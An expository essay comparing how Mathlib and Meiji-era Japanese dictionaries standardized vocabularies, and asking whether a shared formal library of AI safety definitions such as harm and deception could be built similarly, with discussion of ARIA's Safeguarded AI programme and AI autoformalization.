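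Lean 4 also made some of the old definitions a poor choice. One of them concerned ordered commutative monoids. The positive whole numbers under multiplication are an example. They form a commutative monoid, because ab = ba, multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and it doesn't matter how one brackets a longer product. They also have an order that multiplication respects, since a ≤ b implies ac ≤ bc. Mathlib had a single definition for this combination, and further definitions for its variants:

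| | Partial order (some pairs may not be comparable) | Linear order (all pairs are comparable) |
|---|---|---|
| Monoid | `OrderedCommMonoid` | `LinearOrderedCommMonoid` |
| Group (every element also has an inverse) | `OrderedCommGroup` | `LinearOrderedCommGroup` |

Each combination of a kind of algebra and a kind of order could need its own definition, so ten kinds of algebra and five kinds of order could need 50 definitions. To check whether something was a commutative monoid, Lean also searched the ordered versions, and it could report failure only after trying every possibility.

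Yuyang Zhao replaced the combined definitions with separate parts. An assumption in a theorem changed like this:

```
before:  [OrderedCommMonoid M]
after:   [CommMonoid M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]
```

The last part is the rule that multiplication respects the order. Ten kinds of algebra and five kinds of order now need 15 definitions and a few such rules. Lean spent 20% less time on these searches, and the whole library compiled 6% faster. However, theorems about ordered monoids now have to list three assumptions instead of one, and code that relied on the old definitions had to change. The earlier mathematics was correct, and the combined definition had been the better choice under Lean 3.

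### Equivalent and rival definitions

In December 2025, Lean users discussed the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's suggestion that Mathlib should eventually become a "canonical" source for every mathematical definition in use. Chow (2025), in *Mathlib as a source of definitions*, replied that it matters whether competing definitions are provably equivalent.

A number is even if it is twice a whole number, or if dividing it by 2 leaves no remainder. These definitions are equivalent, so anything true of even numbers in one sense is true in the other. But some mathematicians count 0 as a natural number and others don't, and no proof can reconcile them. That difference was enough to make the attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem on the Xena blog false. Chow's example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies. Two common versions are

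∫ f(x) e^(−2πixξ) dx and ∫ f(x) e^(−ixξ) dx

For f(x) = e^(−πx²), the first definition gives e^(−πξ²) and the second gives e^(−ξ²/4π). Someone who combines a formula from one book with a theorem from another can easily get a wrong answer. Chow saw some appeal in choosing one version and having everyone stick to it. Others in the discussion said that "tree", "polygon" and "proper map" each have several incompatible meanings. For graphs the problem is milder, because people can add a qualifier such as "simple" or "locally finite".

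Whether two formulations are equivalent can also depend on which axioms one assumes. The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Chow pointed out that it has several formulations that are equivalent if one assumes the axiom of choice, but not otherwise. Lean includes that axiom, so its users can ignore the difference, but mathematicians who study what happens without it can't.

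Even equivalent definitions are a burden if a library keeps too many of them. Oliver Nash, who works on Mathlib, gave the example of a theorem with five assumptions that each have two equivalent forms. The theorem then has 2^5 = 32 versions, and if the library contains only one, a user has about a 3% chance of finding the version they need. Mathlib does keep some alternative definitions, with proofs that connect them.

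Another participant asked why contributors don't add a better definition next to the old one and prove the two equivalent. Johan Commelin, a maintainer, answered that this might become more common as Mathlib grows. But he said that in the early years, changing definitions across the whole library at once had helped by keeping Mathlib from splitting into incompatible parts.

James Hanson objected to the idea of a canonical source. Some concepts go for decades without a settled definition, and Mathlib's versions have technical peculiarities that no textbook would copy. For instance, Mathlib distinguishes "groups", written with multiplication, from "additive groups", written with addition, so the real numbers under addition technically aren't a group. Hanson agreed that this causes no serious practical problems. Still, a Mathlib definition is partly a decision about what works well in Lean,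 and Chow warned enthusiasts not to sound authoritarian about such decisions.

Mathlib's policy of one preferred definition works best where the alternatives are equivalent, because the same theorems can be proved from any of them. The causal-game, signalling and belief-misalignment accounts of deception are not equivalent. They classify silence and honest errors differently, so the choice between them would affect which assistants count as deceptive.

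### Who paid for it

Mathlib is free and open source. Many people can use it at once, and nobody can easily keep others from using it. Economists call goods like this public goods. Private parties tend to supply too little of them because they can benefit without contributing.

Volunteers and researchers on university salaries did much of the early work. Research grants helped indirectly. For example, the Sloan Foundation, a private charity, and two public funders, the European Research Council and the Dutch Research Council, supported Van Doorn and colleagues. In 2025, most maintainers still did their Mathlib work alongside teaching, supervision or administrative duties.

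Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* reports that larger gifts started in 2021, when the billionaire Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre focused on Lean. In July 2023, de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a nonprofit that develops the proof assistant. They plan to turn it into a permanent foundation after five years. De Moura says that users had begun to expect a more finished product than a research project could offer, and that "without this money, it would be impossible to run".

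| Date | Donor | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Charles Hoskinson | $20 million | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Around 2023 | Simons Foundation International | $5 million | Lean FRO |
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets | $5 million | Lean FRO |
| July 2025 | Alex Gerko | $5 million | Mathlib |
| February 2026 | Harmonic, an AI company | Not stated | Lean FRO |
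| July 2026 | Amazon | Not stated | Lean FRO |

Lean FRO calls Amazon's gift the largest in its history, so it was presumably more than $5 million. The organization also names the Sloan and Richard Merkin foundations among its funders. It pays about 20 engineers to work on Lean's speed, documentation and automatic proof tools.

Gerko's other $5 million created the Mathlib Initiative, which started in September 2025 as a programme of the charity Renaissance Philanthropy. According to the charity's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, the gift was meant to extend the range of mathematics in the library and add definitions useful for programming. Renaissance Philanthropy says the Initiative hires professional reviewers and builds tools for them because a volunteer-run system had reached its limits.

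Some of the donors' support is administrative. Massot (2025), in *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion*, said that help with payroll, hiring and legal questions was absolutely necessary because nobody in the community could do this work or wanted to learn it. The volunteer maintainers still have the final say over what enters Mathlib. One participant worried that outsiders wouldn't understand this, because the Initiative would be the only legal entity with "Mathlib" in its name.

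These sums are small compared with the money going into companies that use Lean. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, reports that Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026. That is 40 times Gerko's gift to Mathlib. The gifts from Harmonic and Amazon suggest that companies will pay for shared infrastructure once they depend on it, but Lean was more than twelve years old when they made those gifts.

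### More contributions than reviewers can read

Mathlib's reviewers were overloaded well before AI systems could write good Lean code. In July 2022, Commelin told the community about a "minor crisis" in the pull request queue and promised a lasting solution (*PSA*, 2022). Three years later, about 1,500 pull requests were open, roughly 50 per maintainer.

Many open requests are waiting for their authors or for some other change, but the Mathlib Initiative estimated in its plan for the year from October 2025 that about 300 were waiting for a reviewer, typically for around two weeks. It called this backlog "the primary constraint on Mathlib's growth" and aimed to answer 90% of requests within a week by September 2026. It planned to do this with a paid editorial team, better training for reviewers and software that sorts the queue. Volunteers had already built a dashboard that records how long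 each request has waited, and had begun testing automatic matching of requests to suitable reviewers. In January 2026, Commelin (2026), in *The Mathlib Initiative*, still named review times among the main challenges.

AI has since made writing formal mathematics much faster than reading it. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) describes three projects done over two to three weeks. With collaborators, Armstrong produced 414,000 lines of Lean about the equations of fluid flow in roughly 48 hours, another 208,000 lines in a similar time, and 270,000 lines in about 36 hours. The total is nearly half of what Mathlib contained after eight years. Armstrong put the code in separate repositories, so Mathlib's reviewers didn't have to read it, but many other people send AI-written code to Mathlib. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman lists AI tools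 as one cause of the growing number of open requests.

Maintainers have also tried using AI for reviews. The tool *botbaki* (Morrison, 2026) is a response to the argument that AI could do the parts of review that are tedious but too subtle for a linter. This could save maintainers time, but they would still have to decide whether a definition is the right one.

Another approach is to put some AI-written code in a separate library. Kim Morrison and Commelin proposed one called "merely true". In July 2026, Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative helped launch Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems write and maintain. People set its roadmaps, and AI reviewers try to find faults in each contribution. Tau Ceti builds on Mathlib, so it inherits definitions that people have reviewed. It also adds many of its own, including those that Axiom needed for its theorem about finite simple groups.

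Companies are building large libraries too. In November 2026, Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* announced a formal version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. The formal version has about 16 million lines, more than eight times as many as Mathlib had in August 2025. Its definitions came from the original text, which mathematicians had spent two decades writing and organizing.

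Mathematicians disagree about how fast to formalize mathematics. Asher wants a project to formalize all known mathematics now, since AI systems can do it. Seven prominent members of the Lean community, including Avigad and Buzzard, support the goal in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) but fear that a careless effort would "do lasting damage". According to Alonso's summary in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (2026), they think that a bad formalization is worse than none, and that it is better to discard poor AI-written code and redo it with AI's help than to clean it up. Alonso also lists the Annals Challenge, a project to state the theorems of a leading mathematics journal in Lean without proving them.

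The case for going slowly is much stronger for definitions than for proofs. Somebody can replace an ugly proof later without changing any other theorem. A definition that thousands of theorems use is hard to replace, as it was for ordered monoids, and an AI system that adds theorems quickly makes the definitions they use harder to correct.

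## How Japan built technical dictionaries in the nineteenth century

Mathlib's contributors mostly formalize concepts that mathematicians have already named and defined, whereas Japanese translators of the 1850s had no words for many of the machines they read about. Japan had kept out almost all Europeans for about two centuries, until American warships forced it to open in 1854. In 1868, a new government took power in the name of Emperor Meiji and promised to seek knowledge "throughout the world". By 1890, Japanese readers had more technical books in their own language than German readers had in 1870.

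Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) argue in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* that Japan could not have industrialized without codification, which means writing down practical knowledge so that people can use it without meeting its author. They counted technical books in library catalogues for 33 languages. In 1870, 84% of the books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 books were in Arabic. The researchers give government dictionaries much of the credit for ending Japan's own shortage of technical books. Their evidence is better for the books than for the dictionaries, and the largest dictionary was a private venture.

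### A Japanese word for the telegraph

Japanese had no words for the telegraph, the railroad or the steam engine. English, French and German readers could recognise "telegraph" in each other's languages because all three build technical terms from the same Greek and Latin roots, but few Japanese speakers knew those roots. A translator could spell out the foreign sounds in Japanese script, but a manual full of such spellings would have been almost unreadable.

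Many translators combined Chinese characters, whose meanings literate Japanese people already knew. In 1866, the government translator Fukuzawa Yukichi joined *den* ("electric") and *shin* ("message") to make *denshin*, meaning "telegraph". Readers couldn't be sure of that meaning from the characters alone, but once they had learned the word, they could easily remember it.

Translators also had to choose the same word for each term. Suppose two manuals share 30 technical terms, each term has three equally good translations, and the translators choose independently. On average, they will agree on only 10 terms, and anyone who reads both manuals has to learn two words for each of the other 20. A dictionary can settle the choice for everyone, and like Mathlib it is a public good. Juhász and colleagues also describe translated books as public goods, because no translator could stop a rival from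 publishing a paraphrase.

Juhász and colleagues give Ishikawa Masatatsu, who founded Japan's first cotton mill, as one example. Ishikawa read Dutch but not English, and the book that prompted the project was in English. Translators in Nagasaki took a year to translate it into Dutch. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after a local lord hired Ishikawa as an adviser. Juhász and colleagues blame the language barrier for the delay, although the translation accounts for only one of the eleven years.

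### Who made the dictionaries

Soon after the Americans arrived, the old government set up an office to study Western books. From 1856 it was called the Institute for the Investigation of Barbarian Books. *Historical Development of English-Japanese Dictionaries in Japan (2)* (Kokawa, Yamada and colleagues, 1996) describes it as Japan's first centralized institution for translating Western books and teaching Western languages and technology. It later became part of the University of Tokyo.

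In 1862, the Institute published a pocket English-Japanese dictionary. Printing 200 copies took a year, according to Meiji Gakuin University. Demand was so high that a revised edition followed in 1866, with reprints in 1867 and 1869, and a samurai from the Satsuma domain had a pirated edition printed in Shanghai. The compilers started with an English-Dutch dictionary and translated the Dutch into Japanese, which Japanese interpreters had long experience of doing. Sakurai (2013), in *A Study of the Translated Words in the Ei-wa Taiyaku Shuchin Jisho*, reports earlier estimates that 60% to 70% of the Japanese words were already in a Dutch-Japanese dictionary of the 1850s.

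A much larger dictionary came out in 1873. Juhász and colleagues say it was printed in 1871 and attribute it to the Institute's staff. Kokawa and colleagues instead attribute it to Shibata and Koyasu, translators at a government office that handled local administration, customs and foreign affairs. Around May 1870, the two began translating an English dictionary by the Scottish lexicographer John Ogilvie in their spare time. They founded a company, Nisshusha, to publish the result, but couldn't afford printing equipment until Tanaka Heihachiro, a rich merchant in Yokohama, offered to pay. They then imported type and a hand press from Shanghai. The government supported the project indirectly by paying both men's salaries, but it didn't commission this dictionary, although it had commissioned the one of 1862.

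The new dictionary had 55,000 words and more than 500 illustrations, according to 奥積's *英和辞書で初めて統計の訳字を掲載した英和字彙について*, a note from the Japanese government's statistics library. Kokawa and colleagues give 5,500 words, which must be a misprint, because the dictionary has 1,378 main pages and would then have only four words on each. Part of the increase over 1862 came from giving derived words such as "unchangingly" their own entries, and Kokawa and colleagues don't count that as a real improvement.

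The dictionary was difficult to keep up to date without public money. A second edition in 1882 added more than 10,000 words, and Shibata had written 5,098 pages of a third by September 1895. A publisher intended to print it but never did, and Shibata died in 1901.

### State and private translation

According to *Translating Technology in Japan's Meiji Enlightenment, 1870–1879*, translators put more than fifty Western works on technology into Japanese in the 1870s. The government often led this effort, but cheap printing and an accessible book market also let many translators publish their own works.

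Meade's *Popular Science and Personal Endeavor in Early-Meiji Japan* describes an Osaka merchant who adapted scholarly translations into a book for tradesmen about inventions. Paraphrases like this are supposed to discourage private translators, because they let others profit from the translators' work. They also brought the knowledge to people who might never have read the scholarly versions.

Juhász and colleagues base their state-led account on a count of translators. Library catalogues name the translators of more than 200 technical books from the 1870s and 1880s. Of the translators they could identify from between 1870 and 1885, 74% had worked for the government. They consider this a minimum, because biographical dictionaries don't list every job a person held. However, officials are probably more likely than obscure private translators to appear in these dictionaries, which would make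 the figure too high. A translator's employer also may not have paid for the translation. By this measure, Shibata and Koyasu would count as government translators, although they worked in their spare time with a merchant's money.

Ministries paid for some large translation projects. *Translating in the Early Meiji Period* (Naganuma, 2012) studies one of them, the education ministry's translation of *Chambers's Information for the People*, a British work of general knowledge. State support also influenced which ideas became standard. *Translation of a discipline* explains that several versions of engineering competed in early Meiji Japan. The version taught by the Glasgow professor W. J. M. Rankine prevailed after the public works ministry chose his protégé Henry Dyer to head its engineering college and the education ministry chose Rankine's books for translation.

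Students at Dyer's college didn't need a Japanese technical vocabulary, because foreign teachers taught them in English from British textbooks. *Making Knowledge Move* (Meade, 2013) describes the separate technical literature that developed for readers outside the college who needed books in Japanese. Many of the early books were translations, but original works soon outnumbered them.

### New words and new books

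Juhász and colleagues measured the growth of the language with a modern dictionary of 300,000 Japanese words that gives the earliest known use of each.

| Period | New words a year |
|---|---|
| Before the 1860s | About 100 |
| After the pocket dictionary of 1862 and its large printing in 1866 | About 500 |
| After the larger dictionary | More than 1,000 |

The Americans brought a working locomotive and a telegraph to Japan in 1854, but the number of new words hardly changed in the following years. Evidently, people needed more than the sight of the machines to create words for them.

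Juhász and colleagues call this evidence "suggestive", and it is not much stronger than that. It is one series of numbers from a period when most of Japanese society was changing. The count includes every kind of new word, and it depends on written records, so a boom in publishing would raise it even if people were inventing words no faster.

The books could also have influenced the dictionaries. *Denshin* dates from 1866, seven years before the larger dictionary. Meade notes that many technical terms first appeared in print in a steam-engine manual of 1869. Shibata and Koyasu also took many of their translations from an English-Chinese dictionary published in Hong Kong. Their dictionary didn't always settle on one word. It gave three translations of "statistics", and the revised edition used a new Japanese word for "preposition". A dictionary that mainly collects existing words can still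 help translators agree, because it shows them what others have used.

The increase in books is clearer. The number of technical books in Japanese doubled about every 44 years between 1600 and 1860, but every eight years between 1870 and 1900. Translators produced only 8 Japanese versions of Western technical books between 1500 and 1860, and the total had reached 608 by 1900. Japan's national library alone has 706 technical books published up to 1880 and 2,823 up to 1890. Most of the new books were therefore probably original works by writers who had started to use the new vocabulary for their own purposes, which agrees with Meade's account.

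### Which industries could learn most from the books

If technical books helped manufacturers, the industries with the most to learn should have grown fastest, and only after the books existed. To test this, Juhász and colleagues estimated how much each industry could learn. They collected 460 English technical books from the nineteenth century, sorted them by industry and compared their wording with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. An industry whose manuals resembled the patents had presumably gained a lot from the inventions of the Industrial Revolution. They couldn't use the number of Japanese translations as the measure, because translators may have favoured industries that were already doing well.

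The measure of resemblance is called cosine similarity:

relevance = (P · M) / (‖P‖ × ‖M‖)

P and M list how often each word occurs in the patents and in an industry's manuals. To find P · M, one multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the products. ‖P‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in P, and likewise for M. The result is 1 if the two texts use words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. Here is an example with three words and invented counts:

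| Text | "spindle" | "engine" | "hearth" | Similarity to the patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 3 | 4 | 0 | |
| Yarn manual | 4 | 3 | 0 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| Charcoal manual | 0 | 3 | 4 | 12 / 25 = 0.48 |

The real calculation includes two-word phrases and gives less weight to words that appear in many of the texts. The scores range from 0.146 for textile yarn to 0.007 for lead.

Juhász and colleagues compared these scores with the growth of 71 Japanese export industries between about 1880 and 1910. If one industry's score was a standard deviation higher than another's, its exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster, and its productivity, which they estimated from trade flows, grew 1.2 points faster. Using later British patents or American patents gave similar results for exports. The estimate was also about 12 points for manufacturing industries alone, so a general shift from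 raw materials to manufactured goods can't explain it.

Across 36 other regions, a higher score went with slower export growth, by 3 points a year on average. In regions that spoke one of the four languages with the most technical books, a higher score went with growth that was 0.8 points faster, which is much closer to no effect than to Japan's 12. In the remaining regions, it went with growth that was 7 points slower. Juhász and colleagues suggest that Japan gained more because it industrialized late and so had more to learn.

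### When the pattern appeared

Japan itself fitted the pattern of poorer countries at first. The study's *Online Appendix* measures growth from 1875 to a series of later years:

| Japanese export growth from 1875 to | Difference for each standard deviation in the score |
|---|---|
| 1880 | −10.4 points a year |
| 1885 | −2.7 (not clearly different from zero) |
| 1890 | +1.1 (not clearly different from zero) |
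| 1895 | +2.8 |
| 1900 | +2.2 |
| 1905 | +2.0 |
| 1910 | +1.4 |

The change came in the 1890s, more than 30 years after Japan opened to trade and over 20 years after the new government took power. This timing is the strongest part of the argument, because Japan's long-standing features, such as its geography or older culture, can't by themselves explain why industries with high scores grew slowly at first and quickly later. *How did Japan catch‐up with the West?* (2026) also finds that Japan began to catch up with Britain only after 1890, mainly through manufacturing productivity. It adds that Japan was over a third richer in 1874 than earlier estimates suggested, and that Meiji growth built on earlier development.

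The effect in this table is far smaller than the headline figure, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Exports that grow by 12% a year increase thirtyfold in 30 years, while exports that grow by 1.4% a year are only about 1.6 times as large after 35 years. The two estimates cover different years and different sets of industries, 71 in one and 40 to 47 in the other. A few collapsing industries may also account for much of the headline figure, since average export growth among Japanese industries was −5% a year even though half of them grew by more than 4%.

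### Schools, foreign instructors and taxes

Other policies could also have produced a change in the 1890s. Elementary school became compulsory in 1872, but many parents resisted, and only 39.9% of boys and 15.1% of girls attended in 1874. By 1890, the figures were 90.6% and 71.7%, so the first large groups of pupils were starting work at about the time the export pattern changed. Juhász and colleagues think the change was too sudden for a gradual rise in literacy to explain, but literacy and books are useful only together, so their effects are hard to separate.

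The government also hired 2,400 foreigners as instructors and advisers, who together provided 9,506 years of work, and it sent students and officials abroad. Both were ways to acquire tacit knowledge, which people can't fully write down, such as the hand movements of an expert spinner. A land tax introduced in 1873 paid for much of this and helped to fund later translation. The idea for the tax came from an official who had translated a book on economics.

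Comparisons with other countries show how much these other investments mattered. India had access to English manuals, but in 1891 only about 0.14% of Indians could read English. The *Online Appendix* estimates that for every Indian who could, more than 40 Japanese people could read a technical manual in Japanese. China expanded its technical literature from about 1,000 books in 1950 to more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, yet average income barely rose between 1950 and 1961, a period that included the disastrous Great Leap Forward. Juhász and colleagues conclude that codification is necessary but not sufficient for development.

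Their estimates cover codification as a whole, so they don't show how much less industry would have gained if the same books had appeared without a common dictionary. If translators had used several words for "telegraph", some readers would have been confused, but others might have managed with a list of synonyms, and the industry data can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Fixing terms in mathematics

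In mathematics, Japan already had a rich vocabulary of its own. Cousin (2017), in *Sur la création d'une nouvelle langue mathématique japonaise*, describes *wasan*, the mathematics of the centuries before 1868. A typical *wasan* text states a practical problem, gives the answer and lists the steps of the calculation. In a book from 1641, a beam 6 units square and 2 long costs 4.2 coins, and the reader has to find the price of a beam 8.5 units thick, 20 wide and 3 long at the same rate. The steps amount to

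(8.5 × 20 × 3 × 4.2) / (6 × 6 × 2) = 29.75

*Wasan*, Japan's traditional mathematics, had words for the sides of a right-angled triangle and a rule for calculating the longest side from the other two. Western geometry textbooks also contained proofs, which derive such rules from stated assumptions. Japanese writers therefore needed new ways to express an argument as well as new nouns.

In 1872, the government ordered schools to replace *wasan* with Western mathematics, although there were very few Japanese books on the subject and no suitable mathematical language. By the early twentieth century, most schools used geometry textbooks by Kikuchi Dairoku and arithmetic and algebra textbooks by Fujisawa Rikitaro. Scholars had accepted the language of these books, and the education ministry tightly controlled which textbooks schools could use. It took about 30 years of writing and teaching, backed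 by the ministry's power, to establish a common language for elementary mathematics.

### Words for abstract ideas

Specialists in other fields, including anatomy, medicine and chemistry, began to publish their own glossaries in the 1870s. *Historical Development of English-Japanese Dictionaries in Japan (3)*, by Kokawa, Tsuya and colleagues, reports that these books often translated the same foreign word differently, which was the problem dictionaries were supposed to solve.

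Philosophy had the same difficulty. As a student at the University of Tokyo, Inoue Tetsujiro found it hard to discuss the subject in Japanese, because some terms had no translation and others had several. With three friends from the university, he compiled *Tetsugaku-jii*, a dictionary of philosophy that also covered fields such as politics, economics and education. The university published it in 1881. It lists English terms with their Japanese translations, but gives no examples, definitions or parts of speech. A reader could learn that "absolute" was *zettai*, but needed Western books to find out what philosophers meant by it.

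Many of its translations came from Nishi Amane, the scholar who had introduced Western philosophy to Japan and coined *tetsugaku*, the Japanese word for philosophy. According to Cho's *Inventing a Language* (2017), Nishi often wrote *firosofī* instead, because imported words seemed to convey Western concepts more accurately than new combinations of Chinese characters. In the 1870s, some reformers even proposed replacing Japanese with a European language.

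These disputes faded during the 1880s. Some writers who had preferred imported words returned to Japanese ones, and many translations from that decade's dictionaries are still in use. Cho connects this shift with a conservative turn in which intellectuals stopped copying the West wholesale. If Cho is right, the agreement recorded in the dictionaries came partly from politics.

Two translators who use different words for a telegraph can at least check that they mean the same thing, because a telegraph is easy to identify. But people who disagree about a word for liberty or personality may also disagree about the idea. Inoue revised the philosophy dictionary in 1884 and 1912, and only the 1912 edition contained *jinkaku*, his word for "personality", which is now part of everyday Japanese.

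## Whether a shared library of safety definitions could be built in the same way

Mathlib and the Japanese dictionaries suggest an argument about AI safety:

1. A shared vocabulary is a public good, so private parties supply too little of it.
2. Mathematicians and Japanese translators got theirs through coordination and steady money.
3. Formal definitions of harm, deception and the environment are a vocabulary of the same kind.

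If all this is true, somebody should coordinate and pay for a library of safety definitions.

The premise about public goods mostly fits, because a company that works out a good definition of deception can't easily stop its rivals from using it. But the company also has an interest in which definition becomes standard, since a narrow one makes its own assistant look more honest, whereas nobody stood to gain in that way from a narrow meaning of *denshin*.

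The historical premise is only partly true. Volunteers and university researchers had built much of Mathlib before the large gifts started in 2021, and Shibata and Koyasu began the dictionary of 1873 in their spare time. Money mattered more later. Gerko's gift pays for reviewers whom Mathlib's volunteers badly needed, while the third edition of the dictionary never appeared. The two cases are therefore stronger evidence for paying for maintenance than for paying people to start.

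The comparison itself is the weakest premise, because a vocabulary can be inadequate in several ways.

### Missing words, incompatible words and disputed ideas

People may have no word for something, as Japanese speakers had none for the telegraph. They may use incompatible definitions of the same idea, as mathematicians do with the Fourier transform. Or they may disagree about the idea itself, such as whether a seller who says nothing can deceive a buyer.

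Each problem has a different remedy. Somebody can fill a gap by writing a definition. Where conventions differ, a formula can convert one into the other. If F is the Fourier transform with 2π in the exponent and G is the one without, then

F(ξ) = G(2πξ)

and a library can keep F and derive G. But no formula can reconcile a definition under which the silent seller is a deceiver with one under which the same seller isn't.

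| Vocabulary | Missing words | Incompatible definitions of one idea | Disputed ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Contributors formalized concepts that mathematicians already shared | Contributors chose one version and connected others to it | Rare, and separate names are usually enough |
| Japan's dictionaries | Translators coined words and compilers spread them | Compilers reduced the variety but didn't end it | Mostly left to politics and time |
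| Harm | Two formal definitions exist | The papers use different notation and inputs | People disagree about defaults and about trading one person's loss for another's gain |
| Deception | Definitions exist, but nobody can reliably identify a trained network's beliefs | The papers model belief differently | People disagree about silence, flattery and honest errors |
| Environment | Engineers have variables for driving but not for office life | Modellers use many languages | People disagree mainly about how much risk to accept |

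Mathlib's methods are best suited to models of the physical environment, because engineers agree on what braking is and a regulator can settle the value of b_max, the maximum braking rate. Deception is the hardest concept to handle this way, because choosing one definition for the library would mean taking sides on what people owe each other.

### ARIA's search for a common modelling language

The most directly relevant project is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by the British funder ARIA. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. ARIA had set aside £18 million of the budget to develop specialised AI models, but cancelled that part. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary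 skills anyway. Dalrymple also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been selected.

Nora Ammann, the current director, explained in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that the £18 million now goes to tools for writing, storing and checking formal models. ARIA has also become less hopeful that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers", so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The change in funding suggests that ARIA considers modelling tools scarcer than capable AI provers, though part of the money pays for faster proof checking and storage.

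The modelling tools are hard to design because a single system can need several mathematical languages. In a power station, for example, differential equations describe the speed of the generator, a Markov process can describe random breakdowns, and a transition system describes the control software. ARIA is looking for a common base, which Ammann calls a "meta-ontology", in which people can express all of these languages and combine the results, because choosing only one would limit what they could model. The researchers are betting on category theory, a branch of mathematics about objects and the connections between them, since circuits, hybrid automata and many other models are diagrams of connected parts.

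Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases. Codd's theory specifies what a table is and how to combine tables, while each company decides which tables to keep. ARIA's language would similarly let people state and combine definitions of harm, but others would have to write them. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, 22 theory projects were supposed to contribute to a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. ARIA now lists at least seven of them as closed.

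For specifications, Ammann gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This could mean at least two things:

- P(harm if the system acts) − P(harm if it does nothing) ≤ ε
- P(harm if the system acts, and no harm if it had done nothing) ≤ ε

In the example of Richens and colleagues, Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients and the untreated disease kills 50%. The first formula gives −0.3, so the treatment passes for any ε. The second gives 0.1, the share of patients who die from the treatment but would have lived without it. For Treatment 1, the first formula also gives −0.3, but the second gives 0. A developer using a common language would have to choose between the two formulas, a choice the English phrase does not require.

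Somebody must also decide which outcomes are harmful and how large ε may be. ARIA is funding research on how groups can deliberate about acceptable risks, and on bargaining methods that combine their preferences. One well-known method, from the mathematician John Nash, selects the option with the largest product of gains. Suppose one plan for a power grid gives residents a gain of 1 and the operator a gain of 8, while another gives each of them 4. The first plan has the larger sum (9 rather than 8), but Nash's method favors the second because its product is larger (16 rather than 8). A method like this can produce a value of ε that both sides accept, even if they disagree about what harm is.

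The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, the first of which is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The maintainers of a formal library could record the government's decision precisely, but they would have no authority to make it.

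The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann's open questions include how to handle maintenance, documentation, standards and governance for the open-source tools afterwards. Mathlib's volunteers struggled with the same continuing work. ARIA's current call for proposals is for security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team then tries to break the software. The call may produce useful specifications of secure software, but it doesn't include defining deception.

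### Risk vocabularies without formal definitions

Other groups have agreed on words for AI risks without defining them precisely enough for a proof. The AI Risk Ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary for documenting AI systems, connects the source of a risk to the risk itself, its consequence and its impact on people. For example, a bank could record that biased training data might lead to wrongly rejected loans and so to unfair treatment. A program can then find every system with the same recorded risk, but it can't determine whether a particular rejection was unfair.

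MLCommons, an industry consortium, tests chatbots using a list of hazard categories that includes violent crime, hate, privacy and self-harm. Testers send prompts from each category and judge whether the answers break written guidelines. This works for comparing chatbots on a sample of prompts, because people or AI models can label each answer.

A proof about all possible answers would need a rule that classifies every text without a human judge. Developers could use a trained classifier as the rule, but the theorem would be about the classifier, with the same weakness as a theorem about a truthfulness probe. For hazards that depend on what happens next, a proof would also need a world model. For example, the advice to take two tablets may be safe for one reader and dangerous for another. The existing vocabularies would still save the people building a formal library much work, since they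 list topics that many organisations already accept, and labelled answers could serve as test cases.

### AI systems that write whole layers of definitions

AI could fill many of the remaining gaps. Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, use the title phrase for translating a complete theory, with its definitions, notation, theorems and proofs, into one coherent library. Their example is the Pythagorean theorem, whose formal version needs several layers:

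1. Basic objects and relations, such as points and being on the same side of a line.
2. Definitions built from these, such as angles and triangles.
3. Notation and simple lemmas.
4. The theorem.

The best method Min and colleagues knew of correctly translated 71.4% of geometry statements in the top layer, but people had already written the layers below, which nobody has done for deception. They also describe a case closer to safety rules. Turning American health-privacy law into computer access rules requires translating the separate clauses about patients, their representatives and minors together, because each affects the others. They knew of no large set of legal rules that anyone had fully formalized in this way.

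AI agents have since built whole theories in mathematics. In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used 30,000 agents to translate a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages into 130,000 lines of Lean within a week. They estimate that this cost no more than hiring a team of human experts.

Formalizing a logic textbook took much more human help. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, used AI agents to produce 85,000 lines of Lean, but experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, assumptions and core theorems. One error concerned the rule that something is true of everything if it can be proved for an arbitrary object x, provided that nothing special has been assumed about x. An agent left out this condition, which the book stated at the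 very end of a long definition. Without it, anyone who assumes that x is even can conclude that all numbers are even.

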